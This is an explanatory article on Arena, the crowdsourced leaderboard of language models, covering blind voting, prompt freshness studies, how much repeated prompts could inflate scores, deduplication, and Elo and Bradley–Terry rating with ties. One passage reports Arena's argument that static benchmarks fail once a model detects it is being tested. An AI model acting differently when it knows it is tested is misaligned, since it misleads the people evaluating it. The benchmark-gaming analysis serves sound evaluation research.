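# Crowdsourced preference votes as an overfitting-resistant evaluation of language models

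## Collecting blind votes from the public

Arena is a public website that uses visitors' votes to rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena computes a leaderboard from millions of these votes, and model developers cite it widely. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026.

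Much of the interest in the method comes from its defenders' claim that Arena's ranking is hard to overfit, where overfitting means doing well on a test in ways that do not carry over to anything else. An ordinary test for language models uses the same questions every time, so a model can learn them. Arena's questions come from whoever visits that day, so there is no fixed set to learn. Whether the claim is right depends on the kind of overfitting and on many details of how Arena collects and counts the votes.

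### Why fixed tests wear out

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), in which the platform's builders describe their method, classifies benchmarks by whether their questions are static or live and whether scoring relies on known correct answers or human preference. Most familiar benchmarks are static and have known answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks that a computer can check. Programming contests such as Codeforces supply live questions with checkable answers. Arena combines live questions with human preference.

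Static benchmarks dominate because they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. They become less reliable over time, partly because of leakage, which researchers call contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which can include copies of a published benchmark's questions and answers. A model trained on those copies may answer the questions correctly and still fail a similar question with different numbers.

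The other is saturation, when scores get close to the maximum. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on a test of 500 questions. They differ by five questions, so luck or a few errors in the answer key could decide which ranks higher. Even a much better model could beat the higher score by only ten questions.

*Chatbot Arena* credits Dynabench, a 2021 project by Kiela and colleagues, with identifying these problems and recommending live tests that involve people. The paper adds that many complex tasks have no agreed right answer to score against. New questions alone would not solve this problem, because a new request for a wedding speech, for example, would still have no answer key.

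### One battle

A visitor wants to complain to her landlord about a broken boiler. The site offers no preset prompts, so she describes the problem in her own words. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* describes an interface with four buttons: one for each answer, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". If she can't choose yet, she can keep chatting until she prefers one model. The comparison is called a battle, and a vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote.

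Arena shows a visitor the models' names immediately after she votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it then draws a new pair, even if she stays in the same chat, and the ranking counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. It therefore excludes votes from comparisons in which visitors pick two named models.

Most battles in the data up to January 2024 were short, averaging 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers of about 269. The typical voter therefore judged a single exchange, with no marking scheme. The builders asked for comparisons rather than marks because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to a common standard, and one person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give nine. Any of them can still say which of two answers they prefer.

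Blinding is meant to stop voters from favouring a model because they admire the company that made it. A model's response can still reveal its name, so the builders used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention models or their makers. The filter catches only names, so someone who uses a model every day may well recognise its phrasing.

Models are paired at random, so voters cannot arrange for a favourite to meet weak opponents, and over many battles each model should face a similar mix of people and requests. Some pairs are still drawn more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* describes concentrating votes on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain and another vote is most informative, and then weighting the votes in the rating calculation to correct for the imbalance.

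The prompts have two jobs: to be new, and to resemble what people really use chatbots for. The builders expected free access to strong models to attract visitors with errands of their own, and the prompts they collected were certainly varied. When they grouped them by topic they found 600 clusters, the largest holding only about 1% of the total. (Variety of language was another matter, since 77% of the conversations were in English.)

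Even in a varied set, some prompts do little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The builders took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model, using a language model in place of a person to pick the better answer (an LLM judge). GPT-4 won about 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A live contest has no maximum score, but when a request is easy enough for both models, the vote is close to a coin toss, and a ranking based mostly on such requests would bunch the models together.

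Arena also lets people chat directly with a single model, and in March 2026 it began converting 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The battles follow an earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder than in other battles, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena discards the battle if the visitor skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from this source is decisive.

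The new votes also had two biases. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects the ratings for them. The company effect appeared even though Arena had hidden the names, perhaps because voters preferred the answer that continued in the style of the conversation so far. Because of the change in the votes, an analysis of prompts from 2023 applies to a somewhat different contest from the one that Arena ran in late 2026.

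### From a Berkeley project to a company

LMArena says it began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and LMSYS, the research group that hosted the early site. Voting began in April 2023. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and one or two thousand more votes came in each day. By 22 November 2026, the text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

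The project became a company in 2025. *Arena*, a profile by the investor Lightspeed, names Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the service's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached 100 million dollars. The chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the figure does not guarantee next year's income.

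In January 2026, LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office (LMArena, *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*). By October its valuation was $3.1 billion, after Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further investment of $200 million (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

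Arena says it draws tens of millions of visitors a month, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. When it announced its October funding round, Arena also argued that static benchmarks stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested. This argument helps Arena sell its service, but the worry is reasonable, and a request about a broken boiler does look more like ordinary use than an exam question does.

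Arena sells its analysis to the companies whose models it ranks, and it runs their unreleased models in battles under code names. It therefore has a reason to keep large developers happy. It also has a reason to protect its reputation for neutrality, since a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to customers. Arena's finances alone don't show which incentive is stronger, and the rules it applies and the data it releases are better evidence.

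### The text ranking in late November 2026

Arena keeps separate rankings for web development, agents, images and other uses. Its text ranking covers everyday chat. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings, listed this top ten for the week of 23 to 29 November. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers, and the figure after each score is the margin of its confidence interval.

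| Rank | Model | Developer | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
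| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

Despite their different ranks, the top ten models are closely matched. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon amounts to about 51 wins in 100 decisive votes. Their intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. The first-place model leads the tenth by 26 points and would win about 54 of 100 decisive votes against it.

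More votes narrow the interval, but slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twenty times as many votes as Gemini 4 Carbon, yet its margin is still about a third as wide as Gemini's. New models therefore have the least certain scores when they enter the table, which is also when public interest in them is likely to be highest.

A model's rank can also change without any change to the model. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first, with a score of 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes. By late November, it had 18,000 more votes and a score of 1504, a difference well within the margin of error. It had dropped to sixth because five models that were not in September's top ten had entered above it.

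### Three senses of overfitting

People who call Arena hard to overfit may have any of three problems in mind. A ranking can resist one and be highly vulnerable to another, so the claim has to be judged separately for each.

Memorising the test means that a model has seen the test questions in training. Live prompts make this harder. The landlord letter, for example, did not exist until the visitor asked for it, and there is no official answer to learn. This protection depends on the prompts being new, though, and visitors can still paste in an old riddle or repeat yesterday's request.

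Tuning to the arena means fitting a model to the kinds of prompts and voters found on the platform, with gains that do not carry over to other uses. This can happen without memorisation, and new prompts do little to prevent it because they can resemble earlier ones in kind even if nobody repeats a word. Arena may make the tuning easier by publishing some of its prompts and votes for research and by sharing conversations with model developers, who can study what its voters like. But outsiders need some of the same data to check the ranking.

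Selection on noise means that a developer tests many variants of a model and keeps one whose high score is partly luck, so the score overstates how good the variant is. Every Arena score contains some luck, and live prompts can add more because two variants never face quite the same questions, as they would on a static benchmark. Collecting more votes reduces the problem, as does measuring the chosen variant again on new votes and discarding the ones used to select it.

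## Checking that the prompts are new

Live prompts protect a ranking against memorisation only to the extent that people keep writing new ones. Arena's staff and a team led from Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, have each counted how often they do. Arena's staff found their figures reassuring and the Cohere-led team found theirs worrying, but the two sets of figures are compatible.

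### Why new prompts should help

Machine-learning researchers normally keep some of their data away from a model during training and test the model on it afterwards. A model that has merely stored its training examples does badly on the held-back ones. Arena in effect gets its held-back data from the public, and the argument for trusting it goes like this:

1. A developer finishes a model, which then stops changing.
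2. Visitors write prompts, which behave like random draws from everything that Arena's visitors might ask.
3. The training data cannot contain these prompts, because nobody had written them yet.
4. The model's share of wins is therefore an unbiased estimate of how often it would win on all such prompts, against the same opponents and with the same voters.

The estimate is also fairly precise. If a model's true win rate is 50%, the standard error over n decisive votes is √(0.25/n), or about 0.9 percentage points for 3,000 votes. The observed win rate would fall within two points of 50% about 95 times in 100, however many old prompts the model had stored.

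Random draws would also be independent of each other, but Arena's are not fully independent. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes in a 2025 sample were the first in their session. The rest came from people who continued the same conversation after voting, in one case to a 118th vote, and Arena counts all of these votes. They share a voter and usually a topic, so 3,000 of them carry less information than 3,000 votes from separate visitors. This makes the estimate noisier but doesn't make the prompts easier to memorise.

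The more serious limit is that the estimate covers only "all such prompts" and "the same voters". A student who has ten years of past exam papers has an advantage on this year's paper without having seen it, and tuning to Arena gives a developer the same kind of advantage. The tuned model's measured win rate would still be a correct estimate of its win rate on Arena, and would mislead only people who took it for something broader.

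Developers have many past Arena prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the Cohere-led audit of the platform, point out that a developer who runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adds that Arena shares conversation data on unreleased models to help developers improve them.

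Not everyone thinks this is a defect. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, a blog post, argues that a model that does well on Arena is one that Arena's community likes, and that readers can decide how much more to conclude. On this view, the unfairness is that some developers can practise on Arena's kind of task far more than others, and the remedy is to release all the data. That would make access more equal, but it would also give every developer the prompts that will be repeated, so the remedy is safer if there are few of them.

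### Arena's count

Dunlap, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The authors include the company's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. People seldom ask the same thing in exactly the same words, so the team compared meanings, using an embedding model from OpenAI called text-embedding-3-small. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

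similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two identical prompts score 1. The team counted two prompts as duplicates if they scored 0.7 or more. They chose this threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging at what score both meant the same thing.

They then looked for each prompt's closest match among the prompts of earlier days. About 75% had no match at the threshold and so counted as fresh. The share began at 100%, since the first prompt had nothing to match, and settled between 70% and 80% as the archive grew. They expect it to stay in that range. In June 2026 the company reported that about 80% of each day's prompts were new. This is mildly encouraging, since a growing archive should produce more matches, but only if the company still measures freshness the same way.

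Some of the repeats are trivial, such as "hi" in various languages, which made up 2.1% of the prompts. Others are "tester prompts", questions that earlier models famously got wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. People ask these when a new model appears. Freshness fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and many of the most common prompts that week were versions of the strawberry question.

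The first votes used to rank a new model come in the weeks when people are trying the old tests on it, so fewer of those votes probably involve new prompts than the average suggests. Developers can also know about old tests, such as the strawberry question, without any data from Arena.

Many other repeats come from one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models in a row. The write-up is inconsistent about how many prompts were repeats when the comparison includes earlier prompts from the same day. It first gives 65% as the share that people had already submitted, then a few lines later as the share that were unique. The second version fits the other figures better. If 65% were unique, then 35% were repeats, and the authors attribute 60% of the repeats to users resubmitting their own prompts. Removing those takes out 21 of every 100 prompts and leaves 79, of which 65 are unique.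 That is 82%, close to the 80% that the authors report. If only 35% had been unique, the same calculation would give 57%.

The authors say that most repeats occur on the same day, but 25% of all prompts matched a prompt from an earlier day. Many prompts must therefore have had matches both on the same day and on an earlier one, which is plausible for greetings and prompts about strawberries.

The team also compared the prompts with existing benchmarks and found that fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in them. A model that has memorised a popular benchmark should therefore gain little from it on Arena. But a prompt that is new to Arena and absent from every benchmark may still be in a model's training data, because visitors paste in riddles, homework problems and error messages, many of which already have answers on the web. The team did not check for such prompts.

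### Cohere's count

Singh and colleagues used the prompts that Arena sends to Cohere when one of Cohere's models is in a battle. They started with 567,319 records, removed the empty ones and the longer conversations, and kept 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. They preferred these raw records to the data that Arena releases because Arena removes duplicates before release, so the released data can't be used to count repeats.

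Singh and colleagues removed 20.14% of the prompts as duplicates on average, and 26.5% in March 2025, the highest monthly share. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% when near-copies (prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95) were included. Singh and colleagues accept that a changing test is harder to overfit in principle, but they conclude that a developer with a large sample of one month's prompts has a significant advantage in the next. They also tested this idea by training models on Arena data.

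Their sample could be misleading in either direction. The team saw a repeat only if both visitors who typed the same prompt happened to draw a Cohere model, so the full stream of prompts probably contains more repeats than their sample did. But Cohere was running extra test models on Arena in March 2025, which gave it a larger share of the traffic. That would have let the team find more duplicates, which may explain part of that month's peak.

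LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's other findings but not the duplication figures. It appeals to fresh data to argue that lucky scores from private testing fade as new votes arrive, but that argument is about selection on noise and has little to do with repeated prompts.

### How both counts can be true

The counts differ in what they treat as a repeat and in how far back they look for one.

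| Counted by | What counts as a repeat | Where they looked for it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues | Similarity of 0.7 or more | All earlier days | About 25% |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Similarity of 0.7 or more | All earlier prompts, same day included | Probably 35% |
| Singh and colleagues | Duplicates removed by month | The same month | 20.14% on average |
| Singh and colleagues | Identical text | December prompts, in January | 7.3% |
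| Singh and colleagues | Similarity above 0.95 | December prompts, in January | 9% |

A lower threshold catches more repeats. A request for "a complaint about my broken boiler" and one for "a letter to my landlord, no heating for a week" might well count as a match at 0.7 but not at 0.95. The two teams used different embedding models, so their thresholds aren't on quite the same scale, but requiring identical text is stricter than either. A longer window also catches more repeats, because each prompt is compared with more others. A window that includes the same day catches people who try the same prompt on one pair of models after another, while a comparison between December and January misses nearly all of them.

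The same stream of prompts can therefore be 75% fresh by Arena's measure, shrink by a fifth when duplicates are removed from each month, and repeat only 7% of one month's prompts in the next.

The most useful figure depends on whether the concern is memorising or tuning to the arena. A model can memorise a prompt only if the prompt exists before the developer collects the training data. Arena's study doesn't count a question as fresh if one person types it on Tuesday and another repeats it on Wednesday, even though no model already on the site could have learned it in between. The comparison between months is closer to the situation of a developer preparing a release, so 7% to 9% seems a better guide to memorising than 25%, at least for prompts outside the long tail that Cohere never saw. The 25% figure is more relevant to tuning to the arena, where earlier prompts can be useful even if they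 only loosely resemble later ones.

### A changing mix of languages

The mix of languages on the site also changed during the period the teams studied. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate Chinese ranking, then fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

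Their figures for the last few months come from battles that involved Cohere's models, a much smaller set than the public data behind the earlier figures. But the general picture matches LMArena's own numbers for 2025, when prompts came in more than 100 languages and slightly more than half were in English.

Recorded shifts in prompt type should be interpreted with more caution. In the same data, the share of prompts labelled as asking a model to follow detailed instructions dropped noticeably, largely because Arena had switched to a stricter labelling model.

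Because the mix of prompts changes over time, last year's prompts are a poorer guide to this year's, which should make tuning harder. But the change also makes recent prompts more valuable, which favours developers who receive a steady supply. It also means that "all such prompts" in the argument for freshness does not refer to one fixed collection, which complicates comparing scores from different years.

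### What repeated prompts could be worth

Suppose that a model wins a share w of its battles on repeated prompts and a share b on the rest, and that repeats make up a share r of the total. Its overall win rate is

p = r × w + (1 − r) × b

On Arena's scale, a model with a win rate of p against an opponent leads it by 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

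A model might be exactly as good as its opponent on new prompts, so that b is 50%, but have learned the old ones and win 90% of those. If 7.3% of the prompts are repeats, it wins 0.073 × 0.9 + 0.927 × 0.5, or 52.9% overall. That is odds of 1.124 to 1, which gives a lead of about 20 points. If 25% of the prompts are repeats, the model wins 60% overall and leads by about 70 points.

In late November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the text ranking. An extra 20 points would have lifted Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth to second.

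The assumption of 90% is doing much of the work, though, as the same sum shows with lower win rates:

| Share of repeats | Wins 60% of repeats | Wins 75% | Wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 5 points | 13 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 14 points | 35 points | 56 points |
| 25% | 17 points | 44 points | 70 points |

A win rate of 90% is probably too high for most repeats. Battles have no answer key, and knowing in advance that someone will type "hi" doesn't make it easy to beat a rival's greeting nine times in ten. Preparation helps most when a question has a right answer that the opponent misses, but the opponent will probably answer a famous trick question correctly too. The 90% figure is especially high for the bottom row, which uses Arena's loose threshold and so includes prompts that merely resemble old ones. A model would have to be good at that kind of prompt to win 90% of them, because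 it couldn't rely on recall.

Another limitation is that the 7.3% is the share of December's prompts that reappeared in January. The calculation requires the share of January's prompts that had appeared before, which is what a developer would care about. The two shares can differ a good deal when a few prompts are very common.

The one direct check on a real model comes from LMSYS, which built the platform. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined battles between Meta's Llama 3 70B and five leading rivals, after Llama 3 had climbed the ranking faster than many people expected. Under looser text matching, about 9% of the 7,327 prompts were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama 3's win rate by less than 0.6 percentage points against four of the rivals. Against the fifth, an older version of GPT-4, its win rate rose from 50.7% to 52.1%, but only 307 battles remained in that comparison, so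 chance could easily account for the change.

Repeated prompts evidently gave Llama 3 little advantage. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns only one model in the spring of 2024, and there is no evidence in the data that Meta had trained it on repeated prompts.

### De-duplication before scoring

Arena discards some repeated prompts before it computes the ranking. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes the rule, adopted in May 2024. First-time visitors often open with "hello", and the builders worried that these greetings would skew the results. They kept only 25 occurrences of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, about a thousand prompts that were mostly greetings. This removed 8.6% of the votes.

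In July 2025 Arena widened the rule to the most common 0.5% of prompts, again keeping a limited number of copies. The wider filter removed around 10% of all votes. It counts prompts by converting each one to a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical texts, which makes counting millions of prompts quick. In January 2026 Arena extended de-duplication to its image and video rankings.

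The filter reduces what a developer could gain from repeated prompts but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 20% of votes come from repeated prompts and the filter discards half of those votes. Repeats then make up 10 of every 90 remaining votes, or about 11%. For the model that wins 90% of repeats, the lead falls from 56 points to about 31.

The repeated prompts that remain are mostly those submitted too few times to reach the cutoff. Under the 2024 rule, a puzzle that 20 people submitted stayed in the data 20 times. Hashing also misses reworded prompts. "How many r's are in strawberry" and "count the letter r in strawberry" produce different hashes, though a model that has learned one will probably answer both.

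De-duplication also affects only the votes that Arena counts. By then, developers have already received the prompts, including the repeats, which is how Cohere could count the repeats.

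## Turning votes into ratings

Ranking models by the share of battles each one wins works only if they all face similar opponents. Suppose one model wins 45% of its battles against opponents with a score of 1500, and another wins 70% against opponents with a score of 1300. On Arena's scale, the first is performing at about 1465 and the second at about 1447, so the first model is slightly better even though it wins far less often.

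Arena's models have never all faced the same opponents. The *Chatbot Arena* launch post says that in the first week of voting, the builders paired models by expected ranking, then switched to random pairing, and added another model near the end. They needed a score that accounted for which opponents each model had beaten.

### Elo ratings and the order of the votes

They started with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. Every model begins with the same rating, such as 1000. Before each battle, the two ratings R give an expected result for model A:

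E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the vote, A's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if they tie. The constant K controls how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The order of the votes affects the ratings, because later votes count for more. For example, two models, A and B, both start at 1000, with K set to 32, and each wins two of their four battles. If A wins the first two, its rating rises to 1016 and then 1031. It is then the favourite, so its two losses subtract more points than its two wins added, and it finishes at 995. If A loses the first two and wins the last two, it finishes at 1005.

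The order of the games also affects ratings computed from real votes. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a notebook from Arena's builders in which replaying the battles in reverse changed the ratings substantially. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir and colleagues (2023) examined a model A that was much stronger than B, which was much stronger than C. With K at 16, A was 483 points above C under a single ordering of the games, but 376 above on average over 100 orderings. With K at 1, the gaps were 269 and 267. The smaller K made the order almost irrelevant, but it also reduced the average gap by more than 100 points. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that a model's Elo score on the programming-contest site Codeforces similarly depended on the order of its submissions.

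A small K also makes a new model slow to reach its proper rating. Arena's builders tried to find a K that avoided both problems, and eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This gave stable scores, but they acknowledged in a December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update that the confidence intervals were too wide, because the intervals measured how much a single run of Elo could vary.

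Elo gives more weight to recent games because chess players improve. Most language models stay the same after release, and Arena has the whole voting history, so it can use all the votes at once. For this reason, its builders switched to the Bradley–Terry model in the same update. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that an online score like Elo never converges, which is useful if the thing it measures is changing and a drawback if it isn't.

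The switch also meant treating different versions of a model as separate competitors. The builders had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When they separated the votes, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. A company can still change a model without renaming it, and the new method then averages the model's old and new behaviour.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each competitor i a single number, θ_i, and sets the probability that i beats j at

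p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two scores. Elo uses the same curve to predict results but calculates the scores differently.

If i has beaten j w_ij times and lost w_ji times, the probability of those results is proportional to p_ij raised to the power w_ij, times (1 − p_ij) raised to the power w_ji. Multiplying this over all pairs gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole voting record under a given set of scores. The fit is the set of scores that makes the likelihood as large as possible. In practice the computer works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

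log L = Σ [w_ij ln p_ij + w_ji ln(1 − p_ij)]

The formula depends only on the vote totals, not on the order of the votes. At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins, added up over all its opponents, equals the number it actually won. Clayton shows in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that fitting the scores is ordinary logistic regression. Each battle becomes a row of data with a 1 for one model, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, and the regression's coefficients are the scores. Arena can add further columns, as it does for style control, and gives this flexibility as one of its reasons for using the model.

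An Arena score is θ multiplied by 400 / ln 10, plus a constant. One unit of log-odds is therefore about 174 points.

The constant is arbitrary because adding 100 points to every score leaves every gap, and so every prediction, unchanged. Votes therefore can't determine the overall level, and someone has to fix it by convention, usually by choosing an anchor model. Early versions of Arena's code set LLaMA-13B, a weak model from 2023, at 800. *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate project that collects votes and computes ratings in much the same way, instead sets the average of its models at 1000.

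Scores from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share an anchor. A sample calculation published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code for the ranking, gives the leading model of mid-2025 a score of 1124. The leader in Arena's live text ranking in late November 2026 had 1527, but the 403-point difference does not measure progress.

### A worked fit

Voters compared each pair of three models 100 times, with no ties. A beat B 60–40, B beat C 60–40, and A beat C 55–45.

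Over all its battles A won 115, B won 100 and C won 85. The results are symmetrical around B, so B's score is halfway between A's and C's. If each gap is d units of log-odds, the model predicts that A will win 100 / (1 + e^−d) battles against B and 100 / (1 + e^−2d) against C. These must add up to 115, which gives a d of about 0.202, with about 55 wins against B and 60 against C. Multiplying d by 174 converts it to a gap of 35 Arena points.

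| Pair | Observed win rate | Lead implied by that pair alone | Lead in the fit | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 70 points | 35 points | 55% |
| B over C | 60% | 70 points | 35 points | 55% |
| A over C | 55% | 35 points | 70 points | 60% |

If B is the anchor at 1000, A scores 1035 and C scores 965.

The fit matches the number of wins for each model but gets the win rates of all three pairs wrong by five percentage points. It can't do better, because the results imply two different leads for A over C. The 70-point leads of A over B and B over C add up to 141 points before rounding, which would mean that A beats C 69% of the time. The direct battles between A and C give a lead of only 35 points. With one score per model, A can have only one lead over C, which the fit puts at 70 points.

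The compromise is closer to the direct result because the route through B combines two estimates and so has twice the variance. The direct result therefore gets twice the weight, and two-thirds of 35 plus one-third of 141 is 70. Keeping the 70-point steps would have matched the first two results exactly, but the fitted scores make the full set of votes about 19 times as probable as those steps do.

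With only 100 votes per pair, chance could explain the disagreement. The disagreement could also be real, if C is good at the things A does badly. A separate test is needed to check whether one score per model fits Arena's votes.

### What to do with ties

The example had no ties, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in three public Arena datasets.

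Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Its earlier code did this by counting each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and each tie as one win for each model. This gives the same scores as half wins because only the proportions matter, although *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* describes the doubling as a way to emphasise wins. According to Clayton, the builders duplicated the data because their regression software accepted only wins and losses.

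Counting each tie as half a win for both models narrows the gap between their ratings. If A beats B 60–40 and they tie another 54 times, A gets 87 wins out of 154, or 56.5%, and its lead falls from 70 points to 45. A gap in Arena scores therefore slightly understates how often the leader wins when voters pick a winner. In late November 2026, for example, 26 points separated first and tenth place. The simple conversion gives the leader 54% of votes, but in a pair with 35% ties, that gap would mean nearly 56% of decisive votes.

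Another approach is to give ties a parameter of their own. In a model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, with d as the difference between the two scores in units of log-odds, the three outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

A wins : B wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

The parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are. If 35% of battles between equal models end in a tie, ν is 1.08, and a 100-point lead lowers that share only to 34%, so a tie is almost no evidence about the gap. For A and B above, the 54 ties affect only ν, and A keeps its 70-point lead. An older alternative by Rao and Kupper treats a tie as a difference too small for the voter to notice. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), by Ameli and colleagues, compares these statistical models on Arena data and adds one in which the tendency to tie varies from pair to pair.

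The right way to count ties depends on what voters mean by them. If they mean that the two models are equally good, counting a tie as half a win for each is reasonable. Tang and colleagues tested this by going through each dataset in order, predicting each battle from the current ratings and then updating them. Ignoring ties in the updates improved the predictions for all four rating systems they tried, even though ties still counted among the outcomes to predict. For the Bradley–Terry version, the average relative gain was 1.1%. On searches, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not produce a similar improvement.

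They also had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts by difficulty and objectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models may give the same correct answer. The gap between the models' ratings hardly affected how often they tied, except where it was widest. The experiment is an imperfect guide to the leaderboard because it updated the ratings after every vote, while Arena fits all the votes together.

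The similarity of the two answers also matters. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions of the same model and 35% of battles between unrelated models. Closely related models also tend to have similar scores, but they still tied more often than unrelated models in most bands of score difference.

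Together, these results suggest that a tie often reflects an easy prompt or two similar answers, and is weak evidence that the models are equally strong. Counting ties as half wins probably makes the gaps between ratings too small, but it seems to have little effect on the order. Bakshi and colleagues found that a rating model with four to six extra parameters predicted new votes better, mostly because it handled ties better, but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

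It is unclear how to count "both are bad" votes, since two poor answers need not be equally poor. *RSI Arena* follows Arena's method and counts them as half a win for each model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis of Arena data. The votes from converted chat sessions contain no ties, which should widen the gaps between scores a little.

### Which models meet, and how much each vote counts

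Arena's builders favour closely matched pairs, and the 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* also gives a more exact rule. It chooses each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate. The standard error of a win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, and the gain from one more vote falls faster still. A pair with 100 votes would therefore come up about 32 times as often as a pair with 1,000 votes and the same win rate.

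Arena's policy of April 2026 is simpler. Public models typically have the same chance of appearing in a battle, but Arena raises it for new and leading models. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Singh and colleagues found that models with private weights had been appearing in more battles than open models.

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some gaps more precise than others but wouldn't bias the scores. When the results conflict, however, the pairs with the most votes have the most influence over the compromise. In the worked example, suppose A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, and A had still won 55%. The fit would then put A only 20 points above B and 40 above C, down from 35 and 70.

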